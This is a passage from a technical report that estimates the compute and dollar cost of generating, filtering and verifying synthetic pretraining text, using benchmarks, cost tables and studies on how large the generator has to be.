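Offline jobs can also reduce prefill compute. If many prompts begin with the same text, the generator can process that text once and reuse the cache. In rephrasing, the source document is usually much longer than the shared instructions, so developers who run several prompts on each document save more computation by putting the source first. For example, if all five Nemotron-CC prompts began with the web page, a generator could process the page once, which would save about as much prefill as combining the prompts into one.

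Generation is also easy to schedule around other jobs. In a large training run, all the GPUs must exchange results at every step, whereas GPUs generating text can work on separate documents and stop at any time, losing little work. Hugging Face used 100 H100s to generate FinePhrase, a 486-billion-token dataset, and gave each GPU its own share of the documents. The job should have taken six days at the benchmarked speed, but it took about two weeks because it ran on spare capacity in a busy cluster and some workers failed and had to restart.

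### Lower precision and speculative decoding

Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data the GPU has to read and leaves more memory for caches. Chips also calculate faster with shorter numbers. The B200 does twice as many FLOP per second in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, and the weights are half the size, so the threshold stays at 281 documents while maximum throughput doubles.

Actual gains are somewhat smaller. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists a 1.8-fold gain from switching a 70-billion-parameter model to 8-bit weights, with 128 documents in the batch. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cites a 1.56-fold gain for SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method from 2022. Rounding the weights can also change the generated text, so developers need to check it before counting the gain.

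Speculative decoding can produce more than one token each time the GPU reads the large model's weights. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the usual speedup as two to three times. But the large model also does arithmetic for the rejected tokens, so the method uses more FLOP to save time. It works best when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, which is less common with the large batches of an offline job.

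Hugging Face tested versions that need no drafting model. They guess the next words by copying phrases from the prompt or from earlier output, which suits rephrasing because a rewrite often repeats its source. The gains depended on the generator:

| Generator | Share of guessed tokens accepted | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 72–84% | +60% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 64–68% | +58% |
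| Gemma 3 12B | 20–24% | −8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23–50% | −16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20–31% | −16% |

Hugging Face suggests that larger models paraphrase more freely, which makes their wording harder to guess. The acceptance rate can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Gemma 3 model accepted 63–83% of the guesses and still ran 2% slower. A second version of the method, which guesses up to 32 tokens at a time, did better with SmolLM2-1.7B, raising its throughput by 75% to about 9,200 tokens per second.

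### GPU-hours and dollars per trillion tokens

The number of GPU-hours needed to generate a trillion tokens is about 278 million divided by the number of tokens each GPU generates per second. The table below applies this formula to two sets of benchmarks. Hugging Face had each model rewrite up to 10,000 web pages as tutorials, and tried 801 configurations to find the fastest for each model. NVIDIA used random text, with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

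Hugging Face assumes that renting an H100 costs $3 an hour and Erdil assumes $2, while SemiAnalysis gives $1.17 to $1.78 for 2026, depending on the type of provider. The table uses $2. A SemiAnalysis comparison implies that an hour on a GB200 costs 1.6 times as much as an hour on an H100. The GB200 has the same generation of GPU as the B200, so the table uses $3.20 for the B200.

| Generator (active parameters) | GPU | Benchmark | Output tokens per second per GPU | GPU-hours per trillion tokens | Rental cost per trillion tokens |
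|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M (0.135 billion) | H100 | Hugging Face | 45,540 | 6,100 | $12,000 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B (1.7 billion) | H100 | Hugging Face | 9,200 | 30,200 | $60,000 |
| Qwen3-8B (8 billion) | H100 | Hugging Face | 6,443 | 43,100 | $86,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b (5 billion) | H100 | Hugging Face | 6,117 | 45,400 | $91,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B (27 billion) | H100 | Hugging Face | 1,724 | 161,000 | $322,000 |
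| gpt-oss-120b (5 billion) | H100 | NVIDIA | 4,685 | 59,300 | $119,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (70 billion) | H100 | NVIDIA | 2,209 | 126,000 | $251,000 |
| Qwen3-235B (22 billion) | H100 | NVIDIA | 1,932 | 144,000 | $288,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b (5 billion) | B200 | NVIDIA | 25,943 | 10,700 | $34,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (70 billion) | B200 | NVIDIA | 6,920 | 40,100 | $128,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (37 billion) | B200 | NVIDIA | 6,463 | 43,000 | $138,000 |

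The two benchmarks differ in software, number format and text, so comparisons are most reliable within a single benchmark. Gemma 3 27B, for example, appears slower than a model more than twice its size. The costs are for unfiltered output.

A B200 running gpt-oss-120b generates more than five times as many tokens per second as an H100 and costs 1.6 times as much to rent. Part of the speedup comes from lower precision, because NVIDIA ran the model in 4-bit arithmetic on the B200 and 8-bit on the H100.

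Some published rates look much higher because they count prompt tokens as well as generated ones. SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* gives 44,489 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120b on a B200, but there are about eight input tokens for each output token, so the GPU generates only about 4,900 tokens per second. The SemiAnalysis price of $0.036 per million tokens on an H100 also counts both, so it comes to $36,000 per trillion tokens processed but about $325,000 per trillion generated.

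Measuring in GPU-hours instead of FLOP can also change R, the ratio of generation to training. Training a model like Marin's, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take about 1.7 million GPU-hours on H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak. Generating all 18 trillion training tokens with gpt-oss-120b would take 1.1 million GPU-hours at NVIDIA's measured rate. R is about 0.6 in GPU-hours, four times the 0.14 that the FLOP formula gives. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, R is 1.3 in GPU-hours but 2.0 in FLOP.

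The FLOP formula underestimates the cost of a sparse generator, which reads many weights for little arithmetic. It overestimates the cost of a large dense generator, which does more arithmetic for each weight it reads and, by using 8-bit numbers, can do more FLOP per second than the 16-bit training run.

### What an API charges

Developers can also buy tokens through an API, a service that runs the model for them and charges per token. In 2024, Nathan Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *We aren’t running out of training data* that a trillion tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4o would cost about $7.5 million in batch mode, which is discounted because results are delayed. Since then, the range of prices has widened in both directions. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those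 prices, generating a trillion tokens by rewriting sources of the same length would cost $30 million, including $5 million for the input.

Open models are far cheaper. Haimaker's *Intelligence vs price*, a vendor's list from May 2026, gives a price of $0.17 for gpt-oss-120b. If that is per million tokens, the usual unit, a trillion would cost $170,000, which is between 1.4 and 1.9 times the H100 rental costs in the table. This fits Erdil's earlier finding that providers of two open Llama models charged less than twice the cost of renting the GPUs. Any company can run an open model, so competition keeps the margin low.

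Only Anthropic and its partners can offer Claude Opus, and its price is a poor guide to the compute it uses. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many parameters the model has, so outsiders can't work out the FLOP per token. The price may also have to cover research, training and GPUs that sit idle outside peak hours. Prices for faster output are a similarly poor guide to compute. Patel mentions services that charge six times the normal price to generate text 2.5 times as fast, while Anthropic charges double for about the same increase with Claude Opus.

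The cost of generating tokens depends on who owns the GPUs and what else they could be used for. Generating a trillion tokens with gpt-oss-120b at Hugging Face's rate takes 45,400 H100-hours, which cost $136,000 at $3 an hour and $53,000 at $1.17. If a developer owns GPUs that would otherwise be idle, the main extra expense is electricity. NVIDIA's eight-GPU B200 server draws at most 14.3 kilowatts, so generating the same trillion tokens on it would use about 19,000 kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $1,900, about 6% of the cost of renting the server.

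## The cost of filtering and verifying

Generating a trillion tokens with gpt-oss-120b costs roughly $100,000 on rented H100s, but few developers train on everything a generator produces. Some outputs stop halfway or repeat themselves, some rewrites add facts that the source doesn't contain, and some solutions reach the wrong answer. Checking for these faults takes compute, and rejecting text wastes the compute used to generate it. A minimum-length rule takes almost no compute to apply but can reject a lot of text, while a large model used as a checker can take many times the generator's compute and reject almost nothing.

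The kept fraction, a, already covers rejected text. The checker needs a term of its own. Let N_v be its active parameter count and j the number of tokens it processes for each generated token. The ratio then becomes:

**R = s × [N_g × (1 + p + h) + N_v × j] / (3 × N_t × a × e × m)**

A classifier that reads each output once has a j of 1. A model that compares a rewrite with a source of the same length has a j of 2, or more if it writes out its reasoning. With several checkers, the developer adds up N_v × j for all of them. The new term is also divided by a, because the checker processes rejected text too.

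The table gives R for a 3-billion-parameter generator that reads one prompt token for each token it writes. The generator writes all the training text for a model with 23 billion active parameters, the size of Marin's.

| Kept fraction | Tokens generated per token kept | R with a checker that uses almost no compute | R with a 3-billion-parameter checker, j = 1 | R with a 30-billion-parameter checker, j = 1 |
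|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.87 | 1.30 | 5.2 |

The largest checker uses five times as much compute as the generator just to read each output once. A developer who picks a small generator to reduce compute can easily cancel out the reduction by checking its outputs with a large model.

### Rules, deduplication and small classifiers

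Rules test properties a program can count, such as length or the share of repeated lines. They run on ordinary processors, so N_v is effectively zero. They can detect a truncated document or a generator stuck in a loop, but not a fluent paragraph that is false. Rules and deduplication together remove much of the text in web crawls. Hugging Face had about 36 trillion tokens left after applying basic rules to 96 crawls for its FineWeb dataset, and the finished dataset has 15 trillion.

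Deduplication removes documents that largely repeat others. Marin's developers removed 12% of the documents as duplicates, which made up only 8% of the tokens because they were shorter than average. The team also deleted every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, so that the model couldn't memorise test answers. According to Held, this removed 13.66 billion tokens, or about 0.05%.

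Both methods depend on shared wording, which makes them less useful for synthetic text. Five rewrites of one page may share few phrases even though they contain the same facts. A generator can also paraphrase a benchmark question so thoroughly that no 13-word sequence matches.

A small classifier learns from labelled examples to score documents. The simplest kind, such as FastText, uses only words and short phrases. One like BERT processes words in context and uses about 0.22 billion FLOP per token, under 2% of the 12 billion that the generator in the table uses for each token it writes. Classifiers are good at recognising a clear explanation or a particular subject. They can't check the arithmetic in a worked solution, and a confident textbook passage with a wrong date will probably score well. Different classifiers also give high scores to different text, so NVIDIA combined several for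 Nemotron-CC to select more varied text.

Small classifiers cost less to run partly because they don't generate text. In *Pulpie*, Minhas and Nigam (2026) describe a 210-million-parameter model from their company, Feyn, that separates the main text of a web page from menus and advertisements. It labels all the parts of a page in a single pass. On a cheap L4 GPU it processes 13.7 pages per second, while a 600-million-parameter competitor with almost the same accuracy processes 0.68. Cleaning a billion pages costs $7,900 with Feyn's model and $159,000 with the competitor, which is about twenty times as much for a model about three times the size.

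The compute needed also depends on when the filter runs. Su and colleagues found that the filters behind the web datasets DCLM and FineWeb-Edu reject 90% of human text, which wastes no generation compute because the text already exists. Rejecting 90% of synthetic text multiplies the generation compute per kept token by ten. Rephrasing therefore takes much less compute when poor sources are rejected before the generator processes them. Scoring ten source tokens with a BERT-sized classifier for each one selected takes 2.2 billion FLOP, less than a fifth of what the small generator then uses to rewrite the selected token. However, only a check after generation can find mistakes that the generator introduced.

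### Reward models and language-model judges

A reward model is a language model that outputs a score instead of text. Developers train it on pairs of answers where people have marked the one they prefer. It reads the prompt and the answer once, so an 8-billion-parameter reward model checking rewrites from an 8-billion-parameter generator processes about as many tokens as the generator did and doubles the compute. Its score reflects what people tend to like, which isn't always correct. The same kind of score can also be used to train the generator, as in SynPro, which rewards the generator for staying faithful to its source.

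A language model acting as a judge follows written instructions and returns a verdict, often with reasoning. A developer can change the criterion by editing a sentence in the instructions, and the judge can compare a rewrite with its source and identify a missing fact. But the judge generates the tokens for its reasoning in the slow decode phase.

*Human or Synthetic?*, a November 2026 study, shows how expensive filtering and verifying can become. Its data is for post-training, when developers teach a pretrained model to give better answers. The data consists of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations, and a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen-3-32B, chose between the answers. The researchers priced both models' work at a commercial provider's rates.

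| | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged | 105,882 | 110,448 |
| Tokens processed in generation | 297 million | 220 million |
| Cost of generation | $15.56 | $12.64 |
| Tokens processed in judging | 2.27 billion | 4.81 billion |
| Cost of judging | $1,052.67 | $2,111.78 |
| Total cost | $1,068.23 | $2,124.42 |

Judging made up about 99% of the total cost in both cases, mainly because the judge voted on each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and the majority decided. With a single vote, judging would have cost about $33 and $66, still two and five times as much as generation. The rest of the difference comes from the judge's price per token, which was roughly six to seven times the generator's, and from its verdicts, which were far longer than needed to name a winner. They averaged about 390 tokens per vote on helpfulness and 680 on summaries.

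In the formula, j was 96 for helpfulness and 89 for summarisation. The judge was also four times as large as the generator, so it used about 31 times as much compute as the generator for helpfulness and 87 times as much for summarisation.

On average, 92% of the votes on a helpfulness pair and 88% on a summarisation pair agreed with the majority, so one vote would have given the same label about nine times in ten. The researchers could also have stopped voting on a pair once one answer had 17 of the 32 votes, which would have saved up to 15 votes without changing any label. They discarded only the ties, which were 0.7% of the pairs, so almost none of the cost came from rejected text.

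A judge with a steady bias also votes consistently, so consistent votes don't prove that it is right. The researchers used a different model to evaluate their trained models, and they compared its judgments with those of two human annotators. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, the model agreed with the annotators 72% and 76% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the annotators agreed with each other only 60% of the time. These figures are rough because there were so few comparisons, but they suggest that human judgment doesn't provide a very firm standard for some tasks.

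Thirty-two votes were affordable because the synthetic pipeline cost one or two cents per pair, while a human annotator would have cost an estimated $1.30. Pretraining developers don't have that margin, since judging at the same rates would cost around $40 million per trillion generated tokens, hundreds of times the cost of generating them with gpt-oss-120b.

### Running code and comparing answers

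An ordinary program can check some kinds of text. It can run generated code against tests, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. Neither needs a language model, so N_v × j is zero, although a developer still pays for processor time. These checks are more reliable than a language model's judgment, but narrower. Tests miss errors on inputs they don't include, and Lean can confirm a proof of a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. Most pretraining text, such as a chapter on the French Revolution, can't be checked in either way.

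Failed attempts use the most compute. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the failures are about as long as the successes, a is 0.1. A generator with 3 billion active parameters then uses 60 billion FLOP per kept token, over 40% of what a model of Marin's size uses to train on that token.

When a problem has no known answer, a developer can have the generator solve it several times and accept the most common answer. If six of eight solutions agree, keeping all six gives an a of 0.75, while keeping one gives 0.125 for the same compute. However, a model learns less from six solutions to one problem than from one solution to each of six problems. This method can't detect a mistake that the generator makes every time. It also tends to remove the hardest problems, because the generator's answers to those vary the most.

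Developers can also repair a failed document instead of discarding it. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) checks documents with code execution, language-model judges and agreement between solutions. It sends failures back for revision or a fresh attempt, up to a fixed number of times, and drops whatever still fails. The limit matters because some documents will never pass, and retries are worthwhile only when a second attempt has a decent chance. If nine documents in ten pass on the first attempt and the tenth never passes, a limit of five attempts means 1.56 attempts per accepted document, compared with 1.11 without retries.

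### Training a small model to imitate the judge

Developers can avoid much of the compute a large judge model uses if a smaller model can learn to make the same decisions. They have the large model judge a sample of the text, train the small model to predict its decisions, and then run only the small model on the full corpus. This is a form of distillation, which transfers one model's behaviour to another.

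A 30-billion-parameter judge that reads 18 trillion tokens once uses 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 43% of the compute for Marin's training run. If the judge reads only a billion tokens and a 100-million-parameter model trained on its judgments reads the rest, the total falls to about 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.2% of the training run. However, the small model also copies the judge's errors. It may learn to recognise a clear explanation, but it is unlikely to learn to find a faulty step in a proof.

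Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, applied this method to web pages. Developers normally use simple programs to extract the text from a page's HTML, then filter it with rules and classifiers. Liang replaced both steps with a language model and a written description of useful training data. The model turns the raw HTML into training text or discards the page. Better extraction alone can also supply more human text, which makes it an alternative to generation. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) found that running several extraction programs side by side substantially raised the yield.

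This produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's from the same pool of pages. Liang trained models of 157 million to 2.9 billion parameters and measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The new data lowered it by up to 12.9% compared with the other two datasets.

An 8-billion-parameter model would need 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to process the 240 trillion tokens of extracted web text in DCLM's pool, 1.5 times the compute for Marin's training run. Raw HTML would take even more because it is longer. Liang therefore trained a cascade of three small models to imitate the large one: a FastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a BERT model with 68 million. In a cascade, the model that needs the least compute usually handles the easy cases, which leaves less text for the larger ones. Even if the BERT model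 processed all 240 trillion tokens, it would use only about 1% of the compute for Marin's run. Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, nearly as many as Marin's model was trained on.

The cascade matched the language model on 94.6% of filtering decisions. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many pages the language model kept. If it kept one page in ten, a filter that rejected everything would match it 90% of the time. The training results are better evidence. For the two larger models, the cascade's data lowered the best bits per byte by a further 5.3% to 9.1%, so the cascade's errors did no visible harm.

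Distillation can also help a developer decide which text to rewrite. *DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a model with 22 billion active parameters to plan whether to drop each passage, leave it alone, delete some lines or rewrite it. Smaller models carried out the plans, and the large model checked the results, allowing up to five retries for a bad rewrite and removing steps that changed little or did damage. The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 300,000 of these decisions and used it to plan the rest of the text. The trained model dropped about 35% of passages or left them unchanged.

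They compared this with fixed pipelines on 40 billion tokens of web text. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks for a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| Processing | Curation compute (10¹⁸ FLOP) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.63 |
| Drop bad passages | 52 | 38.88 |
| Drop passages and delete bad lines | 97 | 39.09 |
| Drop, delete, then rewrite in two steps | 1,236 | 39.59 |
| DataOrchestra | 782 | 39.99 |

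DataOrchestra scored higher than the full fixed pipeline and used 37% less compute. But dropping bad passages alone gave more than half of DataOrchestra's improvement over raw text with 7% of its compute. Whether the remaining improvement justifies the extra compute depends on the size of the trained model. Training the 0.5-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 60 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so DataOrchestra used 13 times as much compute as the training run. For the largest model in the study, with 7 billion parameters and 30 billion training tokens, DataOrchestra used about 0.6 times as much compute as training. Huang and colleagues also found that DataOrchestra's advantage over the best competing method grew with model size.

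### Good documents can form a poor set

All of these checkers score documents one at a time. A thousand well-written chapters on photosynthesis can each earn a high score, although a model learns little from the last few hundred. Synthetic text is especially prone to this redundancy because a generator often produces many documents from a few sources or prompts.

Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, tested whether scores for individual documents predict the value of training on those documents together. They scored each document by how much training on it changed a 400-million-parameter model's error on a small reference set. From a collection of rephrased web text, they assembled groups of 5,120 documents with nearly identical average scores, each covering between one and 20 topics. They then scored each group by training on all of its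 documents together. The group scores varied widely despite the similar averages.

Training the model on the groups with the best group scores improved its results on three tests of free-form writing and reading by 16.9%. Selecting by individual scores improved them by 6.3%, not much more than the 4.7% from random selection. On multiple-choice tests, all three methods gained about 4%, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have missed the difference.

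The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Most of the gain came from one reading test, SQuAD, where the score rose from 7.5 to 16.2. Without SQuAD, the improvement was about 5% for group scores and 3% for individual scores. With groups of 10,240 documents, the advantage on SQuAD disappeared, and group selection beat random selection by only about 0.2 points on average across all eight tests.

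Scoring a group means training on it, which takes far more compute than running a classifier. Jiao and Xiong therefore looked for a less compute-intensive way to tell which groups need it. For each document, they calculated the change it would make to the model's parameters, then measured how much these changes differed within a group. When the changes differ a lot, they partly cancel out when the model trains on the whole group, and individual scores are least reliable. By fully scoring only the 20% of groups with the largest differences, they found 75% of the best groups, compared with 20% when they chose groups at random. A version that examined only a tenth of the documents in each group found 69% and used 27% of the memory needed to score every group in full.

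Marin's developers approached the same problem on a larger scale. They sorted their corpus into 200 categories by topic and quality, ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different mixtures, and used the results to decide how often the large model should see each category. The compute for such experiments belongs in R along with the checker's. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that any comparison with a selection method that needs less compute should include the compute used for discovery. They note that a ranking of individual documents is useful only for the run it was made for, whereas a general finding about which properties make text useful can guide the choice of data for later models, which spreads the compute spent on it over more runs.

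## How large the generator has to be

Replacing a 30-billion-parameter generator with a 3-billion-parameter one cuts generation compute by 90%. This helps only if the smaller model's text is about as good to train on. Several teams have found that the quality of rephrased web pages levels off once the generator has a few billion parameters. There is less evidence on mathematics and other text that the generator must work out for itself, and some of that evidence favours larger models.

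### Tests with rephrased web pages

In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) describe BeyondWeb, DatologyAI's method for rewriting good web pages in many formats and styles. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the smallest on 1 trillion tokens and the others on 180 billion. To compare synthetic datasets, they trained on a mix of 40% synthetic text and 60% text from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset. The table gives average accuracy on 14 benchmarks.

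| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| With Cosmopedia | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| With question-answer rewrites | 52.5% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| With Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| With BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

BeyondWeb beat Cosmopedia by about 5 points at every model size and beat Nemotron-CC's text by 2 to 3 points. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb outscored the 8-billion-parameter model trained with Cosmopedia. With BeyondWeb, the largest model needed 66 billion tokens to match the result it reached after 180 billion tokens with Nemotron-CC's text.

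DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in these results, and it hasn't released the dataset for others to test. The comparison with Cosmopedia is also uneven. Cosmopedia's second version has about 27 billion tokens, so the 1-billion-parameter model must have trained on it about 15 times to fill 40% of a trillion tokens.

Maini and colleagues had Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters each generate 10 billion tokens. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each set, together with 10 billion tokens of web text. Accuracy was 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%, respectively, compared with 45.5% for a model trained on the web text twice. The 3-billion-parameter generator gave about nine tenths of the largest one's improvement using three eighths of the compute, and the smallest gave about half using an eighth.

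Switching to a different generator of similar size changed accuracy more than going from 3 to 8 billion parameters did. Training on text from OLMo-2-7B gave 49.9% accuracy, compared with 48.9% for a Mistral model of the same size and 49.5% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. OLMo's text gave the highest accuracy of the four generators in this test, even though OLMo itself had the lowest benchmark scores.

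Hugging Face's study, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, covers a wider range of sizes. The researchers generated over a trillion tokens, varying the prompt, the generator and the source pages separately. In the standard setup, Google's Gemma 3 1B rewrote educational web pages, and a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. The researchers then repeated the experiment with other generators and trained models, using a prompt that turns a page into a mathematical word problem. The table gives average scores on 12 benchmarks. For comparison, the 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 13.77 when trained on DCLM, the best web dataset they tested.

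| Trained model | 270-million generator | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

The 270-million-parameter generator was clearly too small. Above 1 billion parameters, there was no steady trend with generator size, and the generators with 12 or 27 billion took five to ten times as much GPU time. The 12-billion-parameter generator was best for the two larger trained models, which might mean that larger models need text from larger generators. But its lead was only 0.4 and 0.2 points, and scores in a related experiment varied by about that much when only the random seed changed.

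The apparent peak at 1 billion parameters comes largely from SQuAD, the reading test that also dominated Jiao and Xiong's results. The 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 53.8 on SQuAD with text from the 1-billion-parameter generator, and 42.1 to 46.0 with text from larger ones. On the other 11 benchmarks, it averaged 10.4 with the smallest generator, then 11.1, 11.4, 11.2 and 11.3 as generator size increased. This suggests that scores plateau starting between 1 and 4 billion parameters, close to DatologyAI's result.

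Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) put the threshold somewhat higher in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. At Meta, they had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same web pages, then trained about 200 models on mixtures with up to 20% synthetic text. The 8-billion-parameter generator consistently produced better training text than the 3-billion-parameter one. The 70-billion-parameter generator did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one when rewriting pages in polished prose, and about the same when turning them into questions and answers. They measured how well the trained models predicted ordinary text rather than their benchmark scores, which may explain part of the difference in thresholds.

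The prompt affected results more than generator size did. In Hugging Face's standard setup, scores ranged from 11.8 for a prompt that extracts knowledge into textbook-like passages to 15.3 for word problems, a spread of 3.5 points. Generators from 1 to 27 billion parameters differed by about 0.6 points with the same trained model. Among the other prompts, tables, lists of frequently asked questions and tutorials scored above 14, and Wikipedia-style paraphrases scored 13.1.

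Both studies found that good source pages help, but poor ones are still usable. DatologyAI's model reached 49.2% with rewrites of good pages and 48.6% with rewrites of poor ones. Hugging Face's model scored 14.3 and 13.0, compared with 11.8 when trained on good web text alone.

DatologyAI and Hugging Face both found that summarising helps, and their results appear to conflict only because they used different baselines. DatologyAI's simple summaries improved accuracy by 1.2 points over repeated web text. Hugging Face's summaries scored 1.2 points above the pages they came from, but 0.8 points below DCLM.

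### Why a small model can rephrase

A web page about a bridge might give its length, its engineer and the year it opened. A generator can put these facts in a table without any prior information about the bridge, because it only has to find them on the page and copy them correctly.

When a generator summarizes existing text, the source can supply much of the information that a larger generator would otherwise have to provide. In one of Maini and colleagues' tests, training on summaries of web pages by an 8-billion-parameter model raised accuracy to 46.7%. Training on Cosmopedia, whose generator was much larger and relied mostly on what it had learned in training, raised it to 47.1%.

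A generator can produce useful rewrites even when it is bad at the task. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, the best generator was SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose training had included rewriting exercises. When asked for word problems, SmolLM2 left digits out of 23% of its outputs, and 57% of its equations were correct. Qwen 3, at the same size, followed the instructions almost every time and got 79% of its equations right. But across four prompts, models trained on SmolLM2's text scored 16.6 on average, compared with 14.5 for those trained on Qwen 3's.

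The researchers attribute this to variety. Across 10,000 word problems, Qwen 3 used 40 different openings, while SmolLM2 used 1,897. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 used 1,857 openings and did only slightly better than Qwen 3, while Falcon 3 used 476 and came second. SmolLM2's practice at rewriting may matter more, which would fit the finding that a model's general ability poorly predicts how useful its rewrites are.

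Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for a large generator in *Recycling the Web*. In their method, REWIRE, Llama 3.3 70B reasons about the purpose of a web page, then writes an improved version that adds missing information. Nguyen and colleagues chose a larger model because the method depends on the generator's own knowledge and reasoning. They tested the rewrites by training 7-billion-parameter models and averaging their scores on 22 benchmarks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. Adding the rewrites to good web text raised the average from 42.0 to 44.5, while starting from twice as much web text raised it only to 42.5.

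These results show that the method works, but not that it needs a 70-billion-parameter generator. When Hugging Face ran the REWIRE prompt with five sizes of Gemma 3, scores rose from 13.3 at 270 million parameters to 13.7 at 1 billion and 14.6 at 4 billion, then fell slightly at 12 and 27 billion. A complicated prompt therefore seems to require a somewhat larger generator. Poor source pages don't seem to, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma beat the 1-billion-parameter one in only two of eight combinations of prompt and source quality, one with good pages and one with poor ones.

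REWIRE also shows how much compute a large generator can use. For the 7-billion-parameter experiment, Llama rewrote a pool of 345 billion tokens, and Nguyen and colleagues kept the best tenth. If the rewrites were about as long as the originals, the rewriting took about 9.7 × 10²² FLOP, not counting the discarded reasoning. Training the model on 138 billion tokens took about 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, so R was about 17. Nguyen and colleagues argue that developers can spread the generation compute over several models and more passes, but bringing R down to 1 would take about 17 such models.

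### Mathematics and code

Generator size has a clearer effect on mathematics. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, the 1.2-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose with each increase in generator size. It was 10.6 with the 270-million-parameter generator, 12.4 with the 1-billion-parameter one, then 13.5, 14.0, and finally 14.3 with the 27-billion-parameter one. The score for DCLM was 10.9, so the gain over DCLM was more than twice as large with the 27-billion-parameter generator as with the 1-billion-parameter one. The average over all benchmarks doesn't show this clearly because most of them don't test arithmetic.

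A mathematical solution fails if any step is wrong, and one wrong line can make a whole program fail, so small differences in accuracy per step matter more as the output gets longer. Suppose a small generator gets each step right 95% of the time, and one ten times as large gets it right 99% of the time. For solutions with 20 steps, the small generator succeeds in 36% of attempts and the large one in 82%. The small one needs just over twice as many attempts per correct solution, but each attempt takes a tenth of the compute, so it uses less than a quarter of the compute overall. For solutions with 100 steps, the success rates fall to 0.6% and 37%, and the large generator uses only about a sixth of the small one's compute per correct solution.

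These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that the best generator depends on how hard the problems are. They hold only if the developer can recognise correct solutions and discard the rest. In terms of the formula for R, the developer should choose the generator with the lowest N_g / a, rather than the lowest N_g.

Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared a weak and a strong generator at equal compute. For every solution by Gemma 2 27B, they generated three with Gemma 2 9B, which takes about a third of the compute per token. They discarded solutions with wrong final answers and used the rest to fine-tune models, which means training finished models further on a small, specialised dataset. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the results at two budgets were:

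| Measure | 3 attempts by the 9B model instead of 1 by the 27B | 30 attempts instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with at least one correct answer | +11% | +6% |
| Different correct solutions per problem | +86% | +125% |
| Accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the solutions | +6.0% | +5.8% |

Even the 27-billion-parameter model improved more when trained on the smaller model's solutions than on its own. On the easier GSM8K problems, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model was 4.2% more accurate at the low budget but only 1.3% at the high one. Bansal and colleagues also compared Gemini 1.5 Flash with the stronger and more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro, spending the same amount on each, and Flash's solutions again gave better results.

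Among MATH solutions with correct answers, the smaller, 9-billion-parameter model also had a 7% higher rate of faulty reasoning in a check by hand.

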